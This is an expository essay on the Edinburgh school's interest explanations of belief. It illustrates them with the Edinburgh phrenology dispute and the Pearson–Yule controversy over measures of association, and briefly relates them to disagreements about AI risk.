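# Edinburgh school interest explanations and beliefs about AI risk

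## What it means to explain a belief by interests

The Edinburgh school is a group of sociologists, historians and philosophers who began studying scientific knowledge at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1960s. They asked why scientists believe what they do, about accepted theories as well as abandoned ones. In the 1970s and 1980s, three of them, Barry Barnes, Steven Shapin and Donald MacKenzie, gave an answer that drew on interests. An interest, in this sense, is a person's or group's goal or advantage that a belief or judgement can serve. To explain a belief by an interest is to claim that people hold or keep the belief partly because it serves that interest.

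People arguing about artificial intelligence now often say that companies, researchers and campaigners judge its dangers as they do because of money, careers or loyalty. The Edinburgh authors and their critics used cases from the history of science to argue over what such a claim involves and how anyone could support it.

### The Edinburgh unit and its programme

The Science Studies Unit began as a teaching department. In the 1960s the biologist C. H. Waddington persuaded the university that science students needed courses on science and society, as David Bloor recalled in Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007). The university appointed David Edge, a radio astronomer who had become a science broadcaster at the BBC. Edge took on three people of about twenty-four, with Bloor as the philosopher, Barnes as the sociologist and Shapin as the historian. Barnes had been a research chemist,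 Shapin had worked in genetics, and Bloor had studied mathematics and philosophy and then experimental psychology. Bloor thought these backgrounds mattered a good deal, because three people with a more humanistic training might have looked for meanings rather than causes. Kusch, in *Research guide*, a bibliography of the field, also counts MacKenzie, who wrote on the history of statistics, as a member of the school.

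The three were working against a settled division of labour. *Here and Everywhere* (Shapin 1995) recalls that around 1970 almost everyone allowed that sociologists might explain scientific error but denied that there could be a sociology of genuine scientific knowledge. They looked for a social cause when a belief was false, and thought the evidence and the scientific method were enough to explain it when it was true.

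Bloor rejected this division in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), where he set four requirements for the sociology of knowledge and called the result the strong programme. The university lecture slides *The ‘strong programme’ and scientific anti-realism* reproduce his wording. Explanations should be causal, identifying the conditions, social and otherwise, that bring a belief about. They should be impartial, covering true and false, rational and irrational, and successful and failed beliefs. They should be symmetrical, using the same types of cause to explain true and false beliefs. They should also be reflexive, meaning that they must in principle apply to sociology too.

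Symmetry has caused the most trouble. It demands equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, but Bloor told Briatte that critics had turned it into a claim that all beliefs are equally valid. He pointed out that nobody could state the rule without first dividing beliefs into true and false. He also rejected the reading that scientists ignore evidence. Shapin quotes Barnes as writing that "there is indeed one world, one reality", the source of everything people perceive. So when the Edinburgh authors named an interest as a cause of a belief, they meant it as a cause in addition to the believer's experience of the world.

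### Barnes's two interests

The four tenets leave open which causes a sociologist should look for. Barnes proposed interests in *Interests and the Growth of Knowledge* (1977), which Kusch lists under social and political interests as causes. Barnes treated knowledge as something that people make together and use to get things done, rather than something a lone observer passively takes in. He sorted people's purposes in making knowledge under two broad interests. The first, an interest in predicting and controlling what happens, is visible to everyone. The second, an interest in persuading other people and justifying an arrangement that suits oneself, is usually concealed. The same body of knowledge can serve both. A theory of inherited ability might help a breeder predict the next generation of cattle and also help a prosperous class argue that it deserves its place.

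Barnes drew much of this from older theorists. He took from Marx the idea that thought grows out of practical activity, along with the suspicion that a class will present what suits it as good or true for everybody. Karl Mannheim, the Hungarian-born sociologist who wrote *Ideology and Utopia*, had extended that suspicion from the opponent's ideas to whole outlooks, including the analyst's own. Mannheim had largely exempted mathematics and the natural sciences, but Barnes did not. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas had tied kinds of knowledge to basic human interests: natural science to technical control, the historical and interpretive disciplines to mutual understanding, and critical theory to emancipation. Barnes kept the link between knowledge and an interest in control, but he did not accept that each interest had its own disciplines.

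An interest in Barnes's sense therefore does not discredit a piece of knowledge. Without an interest in prediction, nobody would do science. Readers tend to hear an accusation when the interest is concealed, and the Edinburgh cases mix the two kinds of interest freely.

### Why evidence leaves room for interests

The Edinburgh authors held that past uses of a concept never settle its next use, so each application is a judgement. They used this view, called finitism, to answer the objection to Barnes that scientists' evidence and established vocabulary should together settle what they conclude.

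Suppose the people of a fishing port have only ever used the word "fish" for cod, herring and salmon, and one day a whale washes up. Like a cod, it lives in the sea, has fins and is shaped for swimming, but it also has lungs, warm blood and milk for its young. Everyone can see these features, but neither the whale nor their past use of the word determines which similarities count. The fishermen want to know where such animals feed and how to catch them, so they group the whale with the cod. A visiting anatomist wants to infer from one organ what the others will be like, so she groups it with the cow. Her goal is a cognitive interest, meaning a goal that shapes technical work.

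Tyfield's critical study *The impossibility of finitism* (2008) takes the full doctrine from a 1996 textbook by Barnes, Bloor and John Henry and lists five claims: future applications of a term are open-ended; no act of classification is ever correct beyond all challenge; every act of classification can be revised; successive applications of one term affect each other; and applications of different terms affect each other. In the beach example, once the port has called the whale a fish, it is easier to call a dolphin a fish too, and the port's word for four-legged beasts covers a little less than it might have.

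The doctrine applies even to arithmetic. Tyfield retells an example from Wittgenstein in which a teacher asks a child to keep adding 1 and the child writes 1, 11, 111, 1111. The teacher can correct the child, but the child can always find another unexpected series that fits the corrected instruction. On Tyfield's account, the Edinburgh authors went further and argued that if neither logic nor evidence determines what scientists conclude, social interests must.

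That step is too quick as Tyfield states it. Habit may completely settle a judgement that logic leaves open. Shapin borrows an example from the sociologist Harry Collins. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the right way to go on in an arithmetic class is "10", and at an American sporting event it is "who do we appreciate?" People in both places answer without hesitation, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's advantage. Shapin also lists custom and convention, alongside people's purposes, among the things that guide how a term is used. Finitism therefore leaves open the possibility that interests shape a judgement, but it doesn't show that they do in any given case.

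Historians had a more practical reason to want interest explanations. Golinski (1990), in *The Theory of Practice and the Practice of Theory*, reviews the main alternatives of the 1980s and finds that none explains why particular scientists made the choices they did. Collins showed that a critic can always find grounds for doubting an experiment, but his focus on this freedom left him unable to explain why scientists stop doubting when they do. Bruno Latour described science as a contest between networks of allies, but did not explain why one person joins a network and another resists. To explain such choices, a historian needs to know what the people involved were trying to achieve. The idea also has some psychological support. Chen, in *The Impact of Interests on Conceptual Changes*, cites studies of how people classify plants and animals, which suggest that interests directly influence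 classification itself. Older accounts had held that interests affect only decisions about what to do.

Tyfield thinks the whole foundation is unsound. In his view, finitists treat the meaning of a word as only the set of things people have so far applied it to. But people do apply words and rules intelligibly, and he thinks philosophers should ask what must be true for that to be possible. He concludes that finitism is intelligible only if it is false. This may well be a serious problem for finitism as a theory of all meaning, but an interest explanation requires only a particular dispute in which competent people with much the same evidence judged differently. A historian can establish that from the record without any theory of meaning.

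### Cause, insincerity, benefit and falsehood

Suppose next that the port charges a fee on every barrel of fish oil, and that a merchant who sells whale oil declares that whales are not fish. His neighbours will suspect him, but they may suspect different things. They may think that the fee caused his belief, and that he would otherwise have agreed with the fishermen. They may think that he is lying and privately counts the whale as a fish. They may mean only that his belief saves him money, which would be true even if he had learned it from the anatomist years before he sold a barrel, or they may think that his belief is false.

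People often confuse these four claims, but the Edinburgh authors asserted only the one about cause. A belief caused by an interest can still be true. Modern zoologists agree with the merchant, and they would still agree with him if the fee alone had convinced him. Whether a belief's cause can nonetheless be a reason to doubt it, as in what philosophers call debunking arguments, is a separate question. A belief can also serve an interest without being caused by it. An interest explanation requires that the belief serve the interest, but this is not enough to establish the cause, because most people could find some advantage in most of what they think.

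The Edinburgh claim is about people who mean what they say. If the merchant is lying, the fee explains what he says but not what he believes. An interest can shape an honest person's beliefs by directing attention to some likenesses and away from others, making one problem seem more worth solving than another, or raising the amount of proof that an unwelcome conclusion seems to need. Barnes's concealed interest in persuasion is also compatible with sincerity, since people can fail to recognise their own interests, and the audience they most need to persuade may include themselves. Shapin says the early case studies, including his own and MacKenzie's, traced social influences on respectable science without the tone of an exposé.

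### The parts of a complete explanation

The story about the fee and the merchant is plausible, but plausible stories are easy to invent. To offer more than a plausible story, an analyst must supply four things.

An interest explanation requires two groups who disagree about the same matter, as the fishermen and the anatomist's colleagues do about the whale. If everyone agreed, the analyst could not tell whether a shared interest or the evidence had produced the belief. Disagreement helps the analyst separate the two because both groups have roughly the same evidence.

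The analyst must then identify an interest for each group, a step called interest attribution. The interest may be social, arising from the group's place in society, such as its class. Shapin looked for interests of this sort behind the quarrel in Edinburgh over phrenology, the reading of character from the skull. Or the interest may be professional, a stake in the value of one's own skills, methods, position or field. To treat both sides symmetrically, the analyst must find an interest, or at least the same type of cause, behind each side's belief, including the one that turned out to be right. The analyst also needs evidence for the interest other than the belief itself. Otherwise the explanation is circular, as the sociologist Steve Woolgar complained.

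The explanation must also show how the interest leads to the judgement. The fishermen's wish to catch whales affects how they use the word "fish" only because people who hunt an animal need to know where it lives, and so have reason to sort animals by habitat. Many interests have no such connection to the belief being explained. For example, a fisherman's wish for a higher price for cod need not affect how he classifies whales.

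Last, there has to be evidence that the interest influenced the belief. If the port abolished its fee and the oil merchants drifted back to calling whales fish, that would be some evidence. If the merchants had all trained as anatomists before they went into oil, the fee would start to look irrelevant to their belief. A selection effect can also produce the pattern. Perhaps people who already thought that whales were not fish saw oil as a cheap trade and went into it, so that their belief led to their position rather than the reverse.

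People sometimes come to hold a belief that goes against their interests, and an analyst who knew only those interests would predict the wrong belief. Golinski recounts a case from the historian Peter Galison about a team at the National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois in 1973. Rival groups were reporting neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction in which no electric charge changes hands. The Illinois team expected to find none, and it had an interest in opposing the claim and every opportunity to do so. But the effects appeared in the team's own data, and by December one of its leaders had conceded in writing that he could "not see how to make these effects go away". The team ended up contributing to the discovery.

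### Beliefs about AI risk

An AI risk belief is a view on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance near zero holds an AI risk belief just as much as someone who puts it at one in two. The catastrophe has not happened, so anyone who estimates its likelihood has to decide which earlier cases advanced AI resembles, such as an industrial machine, a weapon or a new species. The people on the beach had to make the same kind of decision, with much less at stake. Informed people who read the same research and use the same systems arrive at very different estimates, and this kind of disagreement led the Edinburgh authors to look for interests.

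In everyday argument, people mostly use interests to explain the beliefs of those they disagree with. Worried people attribute others' calm to salaries and share prices, while unworried people attribute the alarm to grants, attention or the wish to belong. Each side supposes that its own view simply follows from the facts. This is the old sociology of error, which gives social explanations only for mistaken beliefs, with each side deciding for itself which beliefs are mistaken. Bloor's requirements rule this out because calm and worry both need explaining. Someone who explains the worried by their funders must explain the unworried in the same way and, under the rule of reflexivity, their own opinion too.

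## Phrenology in Edinburgh

Shapin studied one of the school's best-known cases, a dispute over phrenology in Edinburgh itself. From 1815 until the late 1820s, educated people in the city argued over whether phrenologists could read character from the skull. Phrenologists could not do this, but Shapin followed Bloor's rule of symmetry and looked for social causes for both sides' beliefs. In 1975 he argued that people's place in Edinburgh society helped explain which side they took. In 1979 he argued that interests had also shaped what the two sides saw when they examined skulls and brains.

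### What phrenologists claimed

Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, worked out phrenology around 1800, and his pupil Johann Spurzheim helped him develop it. According to Davie (2015), in *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind*, they assumed that the mind consists of separate inborn faculties, each with its own organ in the brain. They also assumed that the outside of the skull has the same shape as the inside, which takes its shape from the brain. They therefore took a bump on the head as a sign that the organ beneath it was large and the faculty strong. Gall counted twenty-seven organs. Phrenologists placed feelings shared with animals, such as Combativeness and Destructiveness, at the back of the head, sentiments they thought unique to humans, such as Veneration, at the top, and the intellectual faculties behind the forehead.

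A phrenological reading took a few minutes. In 1835 the Edinburgh lawyer George Combe, by then the leading phrenologist in Britain, examined an eighteen-year-old prisoner in Newcastle. He judged the organ of Destructiveness very large, and those of Combativeness, Secretiveness, Acquisitiveness and Amativeness (sexual desire) large. He concluded that the young man was probably in gaol for an assault connected with women, and that he might also have stolen, though this was less likely. He added that the prisoner was "an improveable subject".

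That last remark owed more to Spurzheim than to Gall. Spurzheim taught that people could strengthen a faculty by using it, as a blacksmith strengthens his arm, and could learn to restrain a troublesome one. He and Gall parted in 1813 because, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Rise of Phrenology in Edinburgh*, Spurzheim wanted to use their knowledge for social and penal reform. *Science and self-assessment* (Sysling, 2018) reports that Gall told his audiences the system was too difficult for them to try, whereas Spurzheim and Combe repackaged it for a wide public. The phrenology that reached Edinburgh was therefore easier to learn than Gall's and much more hopeful.

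### The quarrel from 1815 to 1828

Critics in Edinburgh attacked phrenology before the city had any phrenologists. The philosopher Thomas Brown unfavourably reviewed a French account of Gall's ideas in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1803. In June 1815 the anatomist John Gordon attacked Gall and Spurzheim in the same magazine, which supported the Whigs, the party of moderate reform. Combe read Gordon's article and at first agreed with it.

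Spurzheim came to Edinburgh to defend himself. Kaufman and Blomfield, in *The Museums of the Edinburgh Phrenological Society*, write that Spurzheim and Gordon debated in public in 1816 and that these debates won Combe over. In Davie's version, Combe began to change his mind at a dinner party, where Spurzheim took a human brain out of a paper bag and dissected it in front of the guests. Combe himself gave most of the credit to the observations he made afterwards.

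In February 1820 Combe founded the Edinburgh Phrenological Society with his brother Andrew, a doctor, and several friends. They held lectures, collected skulls and plaster casts of heads, and soon had their own journal. Within fifteen years, enthusiasts elsewhere in Britain had set up more than forty similar societies.

The philosopher Sir William Hamilton answered them in papers he read to the Royal Society of Edinburgh, the city's most respectable forum, in December 1825 and February 1826. Van Wyhe's *Hamilton on Phrenology* quotes a magazine report that Hamilton had shown phrenology to lead to fatalism, materialism and atheism. At least one other writer thought he had chosen the wrong arguments. According to its subtitle, the 1826 pamphlet *Sir William Hamilton and phrenology* shows "the complete inefficacy" of his objections and gives the real grounds for attacking the system.

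In the same year Francis Jeffrey, who edited the *Edinburgh Review*, attacked Combe's *A System of Phrenology* there in a review of more than sixty pages, and Combe replied in an open letter. Much of the exchange was about philosophy rather than anatomy. Edinburgh's leading philosophers belonged to the common sense school of Thomas Reid and Dugald Stewart, whose members studied the mind by examining their own consciousness. Dyde (2014), in *George Combe and common sense*, argues that phrenologists adapted their case to the school's terms because otherwise nobody would have treated them as its rivals.

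In *The Constitution of Man* (1828), Combe argued that regular laws governed human nature and society as well as the physical world, and that people who understood their own faculties could learn to live by those laws. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies, many to people who did not read papers from the Royal Society of Edinburgh.

### Shapin's social explanation

Cantor, a historian of science, had written an account of the debate, and Shapin replied to it in *Phrenological knowledge and the social structure of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh* (1975). Shapin objected to histories that treat knowledge as developing independently of society. He proposed to explain the course of the debate by asking how the rival ideas served the people who held them.

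Shapin began with the social backgrounds of the two sides. The critics came largely from the city's established elite of professors, advocates and literary men, while the phrenologists came largely from the middle ranks outside it, from business and the lower-status parts of law and medicine. Shapin knew the elite well because he had written his doctoral thesis on the Royal Society of Edinburgh, as his *Curriculum Vitae* records.

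Combe and Hamilton illustrate the difference in standing. Both were born in 1788 and went into law. Combe was a brewer's son from a manufacturing district below the castle and became a solicitor. Hamilton, a baronet, became an advocate, which entitled him to plead in the higher courts. He became a fellow of the Royal Society of Edinburgh in 1818 and a professor three years later. In 1836 they competed for the university's chair of logic, and Hamilton won.

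Shapin next explained why people in certain social positions had a grievance. Before 1832 the thirty-three members of the town council elected Edinburgh's only member of parliament and controlled most appointments to the university. A solicitor or brewer could be prosperous and well read and still have no say in the election or the appointments. Such people had an interest in arguments against inherited authority. The last step is to explain why phrenology in particular supplied those arguments.

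Phrenology appealed to its Edinburgh followers partly because anyone could check it. A phrenologist needed only his hands and a chart of the organs, and did not have to defer to a professor's reports about consciousness. The doctrine also treated ability as inborn. If talent depended on the brain, a brewer's son might have more of it than a lord's, and the people running the city had no natural claim to do so. Because phrenology also held that the faculties could be improved, reformers could base practical proposals for schools, prisons and asylums on it. Gall's original version would have suited them less well, because it treated character as inborn but gave much less encouragement to anyone who hoped to improve it.

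Davie points out that Combe thought the working poor could improve only within limits, and only if they accepted guidance from their social superiors. A middle-class phrenologist could therefore use phrenology both to challenge the elite and to justify his authority over his workmen.

This explanation is coherent, but the analyst still needs evidence of the interest from outside the doctrine. The best comparison is with another movement of the 1820s, in which middle-class reformers, mostly Whigs and radicals, founded Mechanics' Institutes to teach science to skilled workers. In *Science, Nature and Control*, Shapin and Barnes (1977) used public statements to show that the founders expected science to make workers more docile. The founders said that studying science would keep men from drink, make them better husbands and show them a rational order in nature. Shapin and Barnes argue that workers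 were then supposed to see the same order in society. The historian does not have to guess at the interest here because the founders stated it publicly.

William Ramsay Henderson, a member of the Phrenological Society who died in 1832, left most of his estate in his will to promote phrenology. He asked his trustees to consider printing *The Constitution of Man* cheaply enough for "the more intelligent individuals of the poorer classes" and for Mechanics' Institutions. The passage, which Kaufman and Blomfield print, confirms that at least one wealthy phrenologist wanted workers to absorb the doctrine. It doesn't show whether that wish had anything to do with why he believed it, since a man who sincerely thought phrenology was true and useful would also have wanted the poor to read about it.

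### The frontal sinuses

In "The Politics of Observation" (1979), Shapin extended the explanation from which side people joined to what they observed, arguing that social interests had influenced both sides' observations of cerebral anatomy. The paper became a standard example of the Edinburgh method. Collins reprinted it in a source book on the sociology of scientific knowledge, and Latour published it in French.

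The dispute over the frontal sinuses is a good case for examining the claim because it concerned a simple physical feature of the skull. The frontal sinuses are air-filled cavities behind the brow, between the skull's outer and inner layers. The two layers are not parallel where there is a cavity, so a ridge above the eyes may have only air behind it. Phrenologists had placed many of their smallest organs in this region. Hamilton counted sixteen whose size no one could judge with certainty because of the sinuses.

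Hamilton's posthumously published lectures, which van Wyhe reprints, describe how the phrenologists had responded. Gall first said that the layers of bone stayed parallel even where there was a sinus. Later he said that many men had no sinus and that women hardly ever had one. Spurzheim claimed that sinuses occurred only in old people or after chronic insanity, though elsewhere he admitted that they made a few organs harder to judge. Hamilton then inspected several hundred skulls and reported a sinus in every one. He found no tendency for the cavities to grow with age, and the smallest he saw was in the skull of a 100-year-old woman.

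For years phrenologists had reported that the bumps on people's brows matched their characters. Hamilton concluded that if those bumps did not follow the shape of the brain, the brain could not explain the match, and phrenologists must have been adjusting their accounts of people's characters to fit their heads. He thought that "any given head could always be explained in harmony with any given character", because phrenologists had no standard for measuring an organ, described traits vaguely, and could appeal to a person's "temperament" or "activity" when the result looked wrong.

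Hamilton therefore ignored individual cases and tested general claims. Gall had claimed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, was the organ of sexual desire, and his followers said that it was proportionally smaller in females and in the young. Hamilton wrote that he had weighed the brains of more than a thousand animals and people, from over fifty species. He reported that the cerebellum weighed one-seventh as much as the rest of the brain in women and one-eighth as much in men, and that it reached its full proportion long before puberty. He also compared murderers' skulls in the university's museum with about two hundred ordinary skulls, and found that the murderers had smaller organs of Destructiveness than average.

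Phrenologists reported that the sinuses were rare and Hamilton reported that they were universal, as each side's case required. Modern anatomists mostly agree with Hamilton, since sinuses are normal in adults of both sexes. But a minority of adults have none, so he too was wrong in the direction that helped his case. Anyone who looked for a distorting influence only among the phrenologists would miss his error.

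But a person's theory can distort observation whatever their social class. A duke who believed in phrenology would have needed the sinuses to be small as much as a brewer's son did. For class to explain the observation, it would have to do more than lead people to phrenology. Comparing phrenologists of different rank could test this. Sir George Mackenzie, a baronet, published *Illustrations of Phrenology* in 1820. If men like him described the brow in the same terms as Combe, their shared doctrine would be enough to explain what they saw, and class would add nothing to the explanation.

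The materials each side worked with may also have mattered. Phrenologists spent much of their time on living heads and plaster casts, which don't show the inside of the bone. Someone who worked that way for years could easily come to think the cavities are rare. This is still a social explanation in a broad sense, because the phrenologists' training and habits led them to work on casts, but it doesn't require the error to serve anyone's interest.

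### Cantor's critique and Shapin's answer

Cantor (1975) replied in the same volume of the journal with *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate*. He accepts many aspects of Shapin's historical thesis but disputes some particulars, objects to the assumptions behind the sociological programme and rejects the claim that Shapin had explained the debate in social terms. One can consistently accept the history and reject the explanation, because two groups may differ in social standing and also disagree about the brain without the first difference having produced the second.

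Cantor noticed that Shapin sometimes blurred this point by writing that a social conflict was "reflected" in an intellectual one, which is a weaker claim than an explanation. It requires only that the two conflicts have a similar shape, while an explanation requires that the intellectual conflict would have gone differently without the social one.

The order of events makes that hard to show for the critics. Brown had attacked Gall in 1803, and Gordon wrote his article five years before the Phrenological Society existed. Edinburgh had no organised movement of reforming phrenologists yet, so neither critic could have been defending the elite against one. An interest explanation could still be right, since people may dislike an idea before anyone organises around it, but it would have to rest on an interest the critics already had in 1803.

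Professional interest fits the critics better than class does. Hamilton, a philosopher who had spent his life studying consciousness, wrote openly that this study and Gall's study of cerebral organs were "mere foolishness to each other", and that success for one meant the overthrow of the other. Gordon taught anatomy, and two foreigners were claiming to have transformed his subject. These professional stakes explain why the men paid attention to phrenology and fought it so hard. But they might still have rejected it if they had had less to lose, because their objections were good.

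Shapin gave his general answer to critics in a later survey of the field, *History of Science and its Sociological Reconstructions*, where he wrote that one can either debate whether a historical sociology of scientific knowledge is possible or do it. His model was the Polish physician Ludwik Fleck, who developed his theory from a study of a single episode in the history of medicine. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks that no such explanation could succeed, but it does not address Cantor's narrower complaint about this particular explanation. The 1979 paper does not address that complaint either if the phrenologists' shared theory is enough to account for their anatomy.

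### Conservatives, careerists and customers

Roger Cooter extended the social interpretation of phrenology from Edinburgh to the whole country in *The Cultural Meaning of Popular Science* (1984). Like Shapin, he saw phrenology as a science that the rising middle classes used to press for reform and establish their own position. He also tried to describe what believing in phrenology felt like. Davie borrows his comparison with a Victorian doll's house, whose open front reveals an orderly set of rooms, each with its own function. The historian Courtney Thompson, in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Mixed Bag #18*, praises the book for treating phrenology as a science rather than a joke, but notes that it contains little about gender or race.

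Van Wyhe challenged the whole line of interpretation in *Was Phrenology a Reform Science?* (2004) and in a book of the same year. In Sysling's summary, he argued that some people used phrenology to call for reform, but many did not, and some put it to conservative uses. He thought knowing phrenology gave a person "an argumentative weight to throw onto the side of whatever endeavours they pursued". He preferred to call phrenology a science of personal authority.

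How phrenology was used in arguments about race supports him. The University of Edinburgh's *Phrenology and Edinburgh* describes how phrenologists in the city compared skulls from around the world, ranked white people highest and so helped to justify empire. Combe also ranked skulls by race, but he opposed slavery all his life and doubted the value of imperial expansion. So people who shared a doctrine and a method of measurement could reach opposite political conclusions.

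Later customers often had no political purpose. Sysling studied more than 160 charts that phrenologists filled in for paying clients between 1840 and 1940. Practitioners worked on the piers at Blackpool and Brighton, and people went to them for entertainment or to learn about themselves. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace had his head read at least three times and was still impressed in old age. This is only a limited objection to Shapin's argument, which was about Edinburgh in the 1820s. But it shows that nobody can infer a believer's social aims from the content of phrenology alone, so evidence about the aims of Edinburgh's phrenologists has to come from Edinburgh itself.

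Some of that evidence is awkward for him. Henderson, who left his money to the cause, was the son of a former Lord Provost, the head of the same town council that shut most of the middle class out of power. But his father had started as a seed merchant before becoming a banker, so the family could equally be an example of new commercial wealth. Two of the five men who managed the bequest in 1832 were advocates, like Hamilton. The Society also appealed to medical men. By Kaufman and Blomfield's count, they made up about one in six of the more than six hundred members it had over its lifetime. Some doctors who ran asylums became converts, and *Phrenology and British alienists, c. 1825–1845* treats them as a starting point for the history of nineteenth-century psychiatry. An asylum doctor of any social rank had reason to welcome a theory that traced madness to a particular organ of the brain.

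Van Wyhe also offers a different motive for Hamilton. In 1820 Hamilton had lost the chair of moral philosophy to a Tory because of his own Whig politics, so he had not always been a successful insider. Van Wyhe suggests that he attacked phrenology to raise his status and that this perhaps helped him to win the chair of logic in 1836. Van Wyhe presents this as an alternative to Shapin's class conflict, but it is also an interest explanation, based on Hamilton's career instead of his class. The evidence for it is thin. Hamilton was appointed ten years after the papers, the Whigs had come to power in between, and van Wyhe allows that their victory may have helped. Hamilton also did not need to weigh a thousand brains to please the electors. He said that he had settled the point about phrenology early and continued because he had found something new about the cerebellum.

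The 1975 argument is strongest as an explanation of why phrenology attracted people. It gave those outside the elite a way to speak with authority about human nature, and Henderson's will and Combe's career both suggest that the two men valued it for that. The Society printed the names of everyone who joined between 1820 and April 1826, so a historian can look up their occupations. But judging how much the argument explains also requires comparing members with people who did not join. Most of Edinburgh's solicitors, merchants and doctors never joined, although they had the same grievances and could have heard the same lectures. Their position may explain why phrenology found more recruits among them than among professors, but something else must explain why only some of them were convinced.

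## Pearson and Yule on measuring association

Phrenology turned out to be wrong, so it is easy to go back to looking for social causes only on the losing side. MacKenzie studied a dispute where this is harder. In 1900 two London statisticians, Karl Pearson and his former student George Udny Yule, published rival ways of measuring how closely two characteristics go together when people either have or lack each one, as with vaccination and recovery from smallpox. Over the next decade or so they and their allies fell into what *Pioneers of Sociological Science* calls "a fierce controversy". Neither man's formula contains a mathematical mistake, and statisticians still use both approaches.

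MacKenzie argued that Pearson preferred his formula because he was committed to eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by influencing who has children. He also argued that eugenics served the professional middle class. If both claims are right, class interests influenced Pearson's choice of formula.

### Three epidemics and three rankings

Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, began with the smallpox epidemic in Sheffield in 1887–88.

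| Sheffield | Recovered | Died | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 3,951 | 200 | 4,151 |
| Unvaccinated | 278 | 274 | 552 |
| Total | 4,229 | 474 | 4,703 |

About 95 per cent of the vaccinated patients recovered, against 50 per cent of the unvaccinated. These percentages are enough to show that vaccination and recovery were associated, without a coefficient. It is harder to tell whether the association was stronger in Sheffield than in other places. Yule compared Sheffield with a mild epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, where 158 of the 357 patients were unvaccinated, and with 11,426 patients at the Homerton and Fulham hospitals in London.

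The obvious method is to subtract the recovery rate of unvaccinated patients from that of vaccinated patients. This puts Leicester far behind, but unfairly, because its epidemic was so mild that 88 per cent of the unvaccinated patients recovered. The difference could not have been more than 0.12 even if every vaccinated patient had lived.

One can also start from the outcome and subtract the proportion of the dead who were vaccinated from the proportion of survivors who were. Leicester then ranks above London. Or one can count how many more vaccinated patients recovered than expected by chance. If vaccination had made no difference in Sheffield, about 3,733 vaccinated patients would have recovered. The actual number was 3,951, and the surplus of 218 is 0.046 of all patients. London ranks first by this method.

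| Measure | Sheffield | Leicester | Homerton and Fulham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in recovery rates | 0.448 | 0.110 | 0.358 |
| Difference in proportion vaccinated | 0.512 | 0.491 | 0.466 |
| Surplus of vaccinated recoveries | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Yule's Q | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The three simple measures would agree if every place had the same proportion of vaccinated patients and the same death rate. In real epidemics these vary, so Yule wanted a coefficient that would work despite the differences.

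### Q and phi

Call the four numbers in the Sheffield table *a* (vaccinated and recovered), *b* (vaccinated and died), *c* (unvaccinated and recovered) and *d* (unvaccinated and died). In 1900 Yule had proposed this coefficient, which he called Q:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

For Sheffield, *ad* is 1,082,574 and *bc* is 55,600, so Q is 1,026,974 divided by 1,138,174, or about 0.90.

The phi coefficient has the same numerator and a different denominator:

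phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For Sheffield this comes to about 0.48. Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, the one statisticians use for heights and weights, applied to people who score 1 or 0 for vaccination and for recovery.

Both coefficients are zero when there is no association. Q is 1 if either *b* or *c* is zero, so it would be 1 in a town where every vaccinated patient recovered, even if most of the unvaccinated recovered too. Phi is 1 only if *b* and *c* are both zero, which here means that every vaccinated patient recovers and every unvaccinated patient dies.

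Yule explained why he wanted a measure like Q by imagining a hospital that tries out a new remedy. The doctors give it to a few patients at first, then to half of them, and finally to nearly all, while the death rates among treated and untreated patients each stay constant. Q also stays constant, but phi and the coefficient Pearson preferred rise until about half the patients are getting the remedy and then fall. Yule thought any man of ordinary intelligence would find this puzzling, because the remedy had worked equally well all along. The same problem arose with smallpox, where the number of people vaccinated depended largely on how keenly local authorities enforced the law.

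In 1912 Yule added the coefficient of colligation, which is related to Q and equals the phi that a table would have if half the patients were vaccinated and half of all patients recovered. He said it would take an "omnipotent demon of unpleasant character" to bring this about in Sheffield. The new coefficient was 0.63 for Sheffield, 0.57 for Leicester and 0.50 for London, and Q ranks the three cities in the same order.

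Yule thought any coefficient that met a few basic conditions was legitimate, and he did not claim that any of these was the true measure. He thought a statistician should choose among them for simplicity, clear meaning and ease of algebra.

### Pearson's hidden variables

Pearson thought there was a true value to find. He supposed that a continuous quantity lay behind each either-or characteristic, and that the table recorded only whether a person was above or below some level of that quantity. He presented his own smallpox table this way, putting recovery and death under the heading "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred" and the presence or absence of a vaccination scar under "Degree of effective vaccination".

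Statisticians now call Pearson's measure the tetrachoric coefficient. Let X be the hidden quantity behind vaccination and Y the one behind recovery, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. He assumed that X and Y followed a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. The totals of the table then fix the thresholds. In Sheffield 88.3 per cent of patients were vaccinated, and 88.3 per cent of a bell curve lies above −1.19, so the threshold for vaccination, *h*, is −1.19. Since 89.9 per cent recovered, the threshold for recovery, *k*, is −1.28.

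It remains to find the correlation *r* between X and Y that puts the right proportion of people above both thresholds:

P(X > h and Y > k) = a / N

Here N is the total number of patients, so the right-hand side is 3,951/4,703, or about 0.84. The left-hand side is the volume under the normal surface beyond both thresholds:

∫ₕ^∞ ∫ₖ^∞ exp[−(x² − 2rxy + y²) / 2(1 − r²)] / [2π√(1 − r²)] dy dx

If *r* were 0, the volume would be about 0.79. It grows with *r* and reaches the required 0.84 when *r* is about 0.77. The other three cells must then be right as well, because the totals are fixed. A computer finds the answer at once, but Pearson had to expand the equation as a series in powers of *r*. Yule reported that four terms might be enough in an easy case, while twelve might barely be enough in a hard one.

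Data on the same 4,703 patients give 0.90, 0.48 or 0.77, depending on the measure. If Pearson's assumption is true, his figure is worth the labour of calculating it, because it estimates the same quantity that one gets by measuring two continuous characteristics directly. A researcher can therefore compare it with, for example, the correlation between the heights of fathers and sons, which isn't possible with Q.

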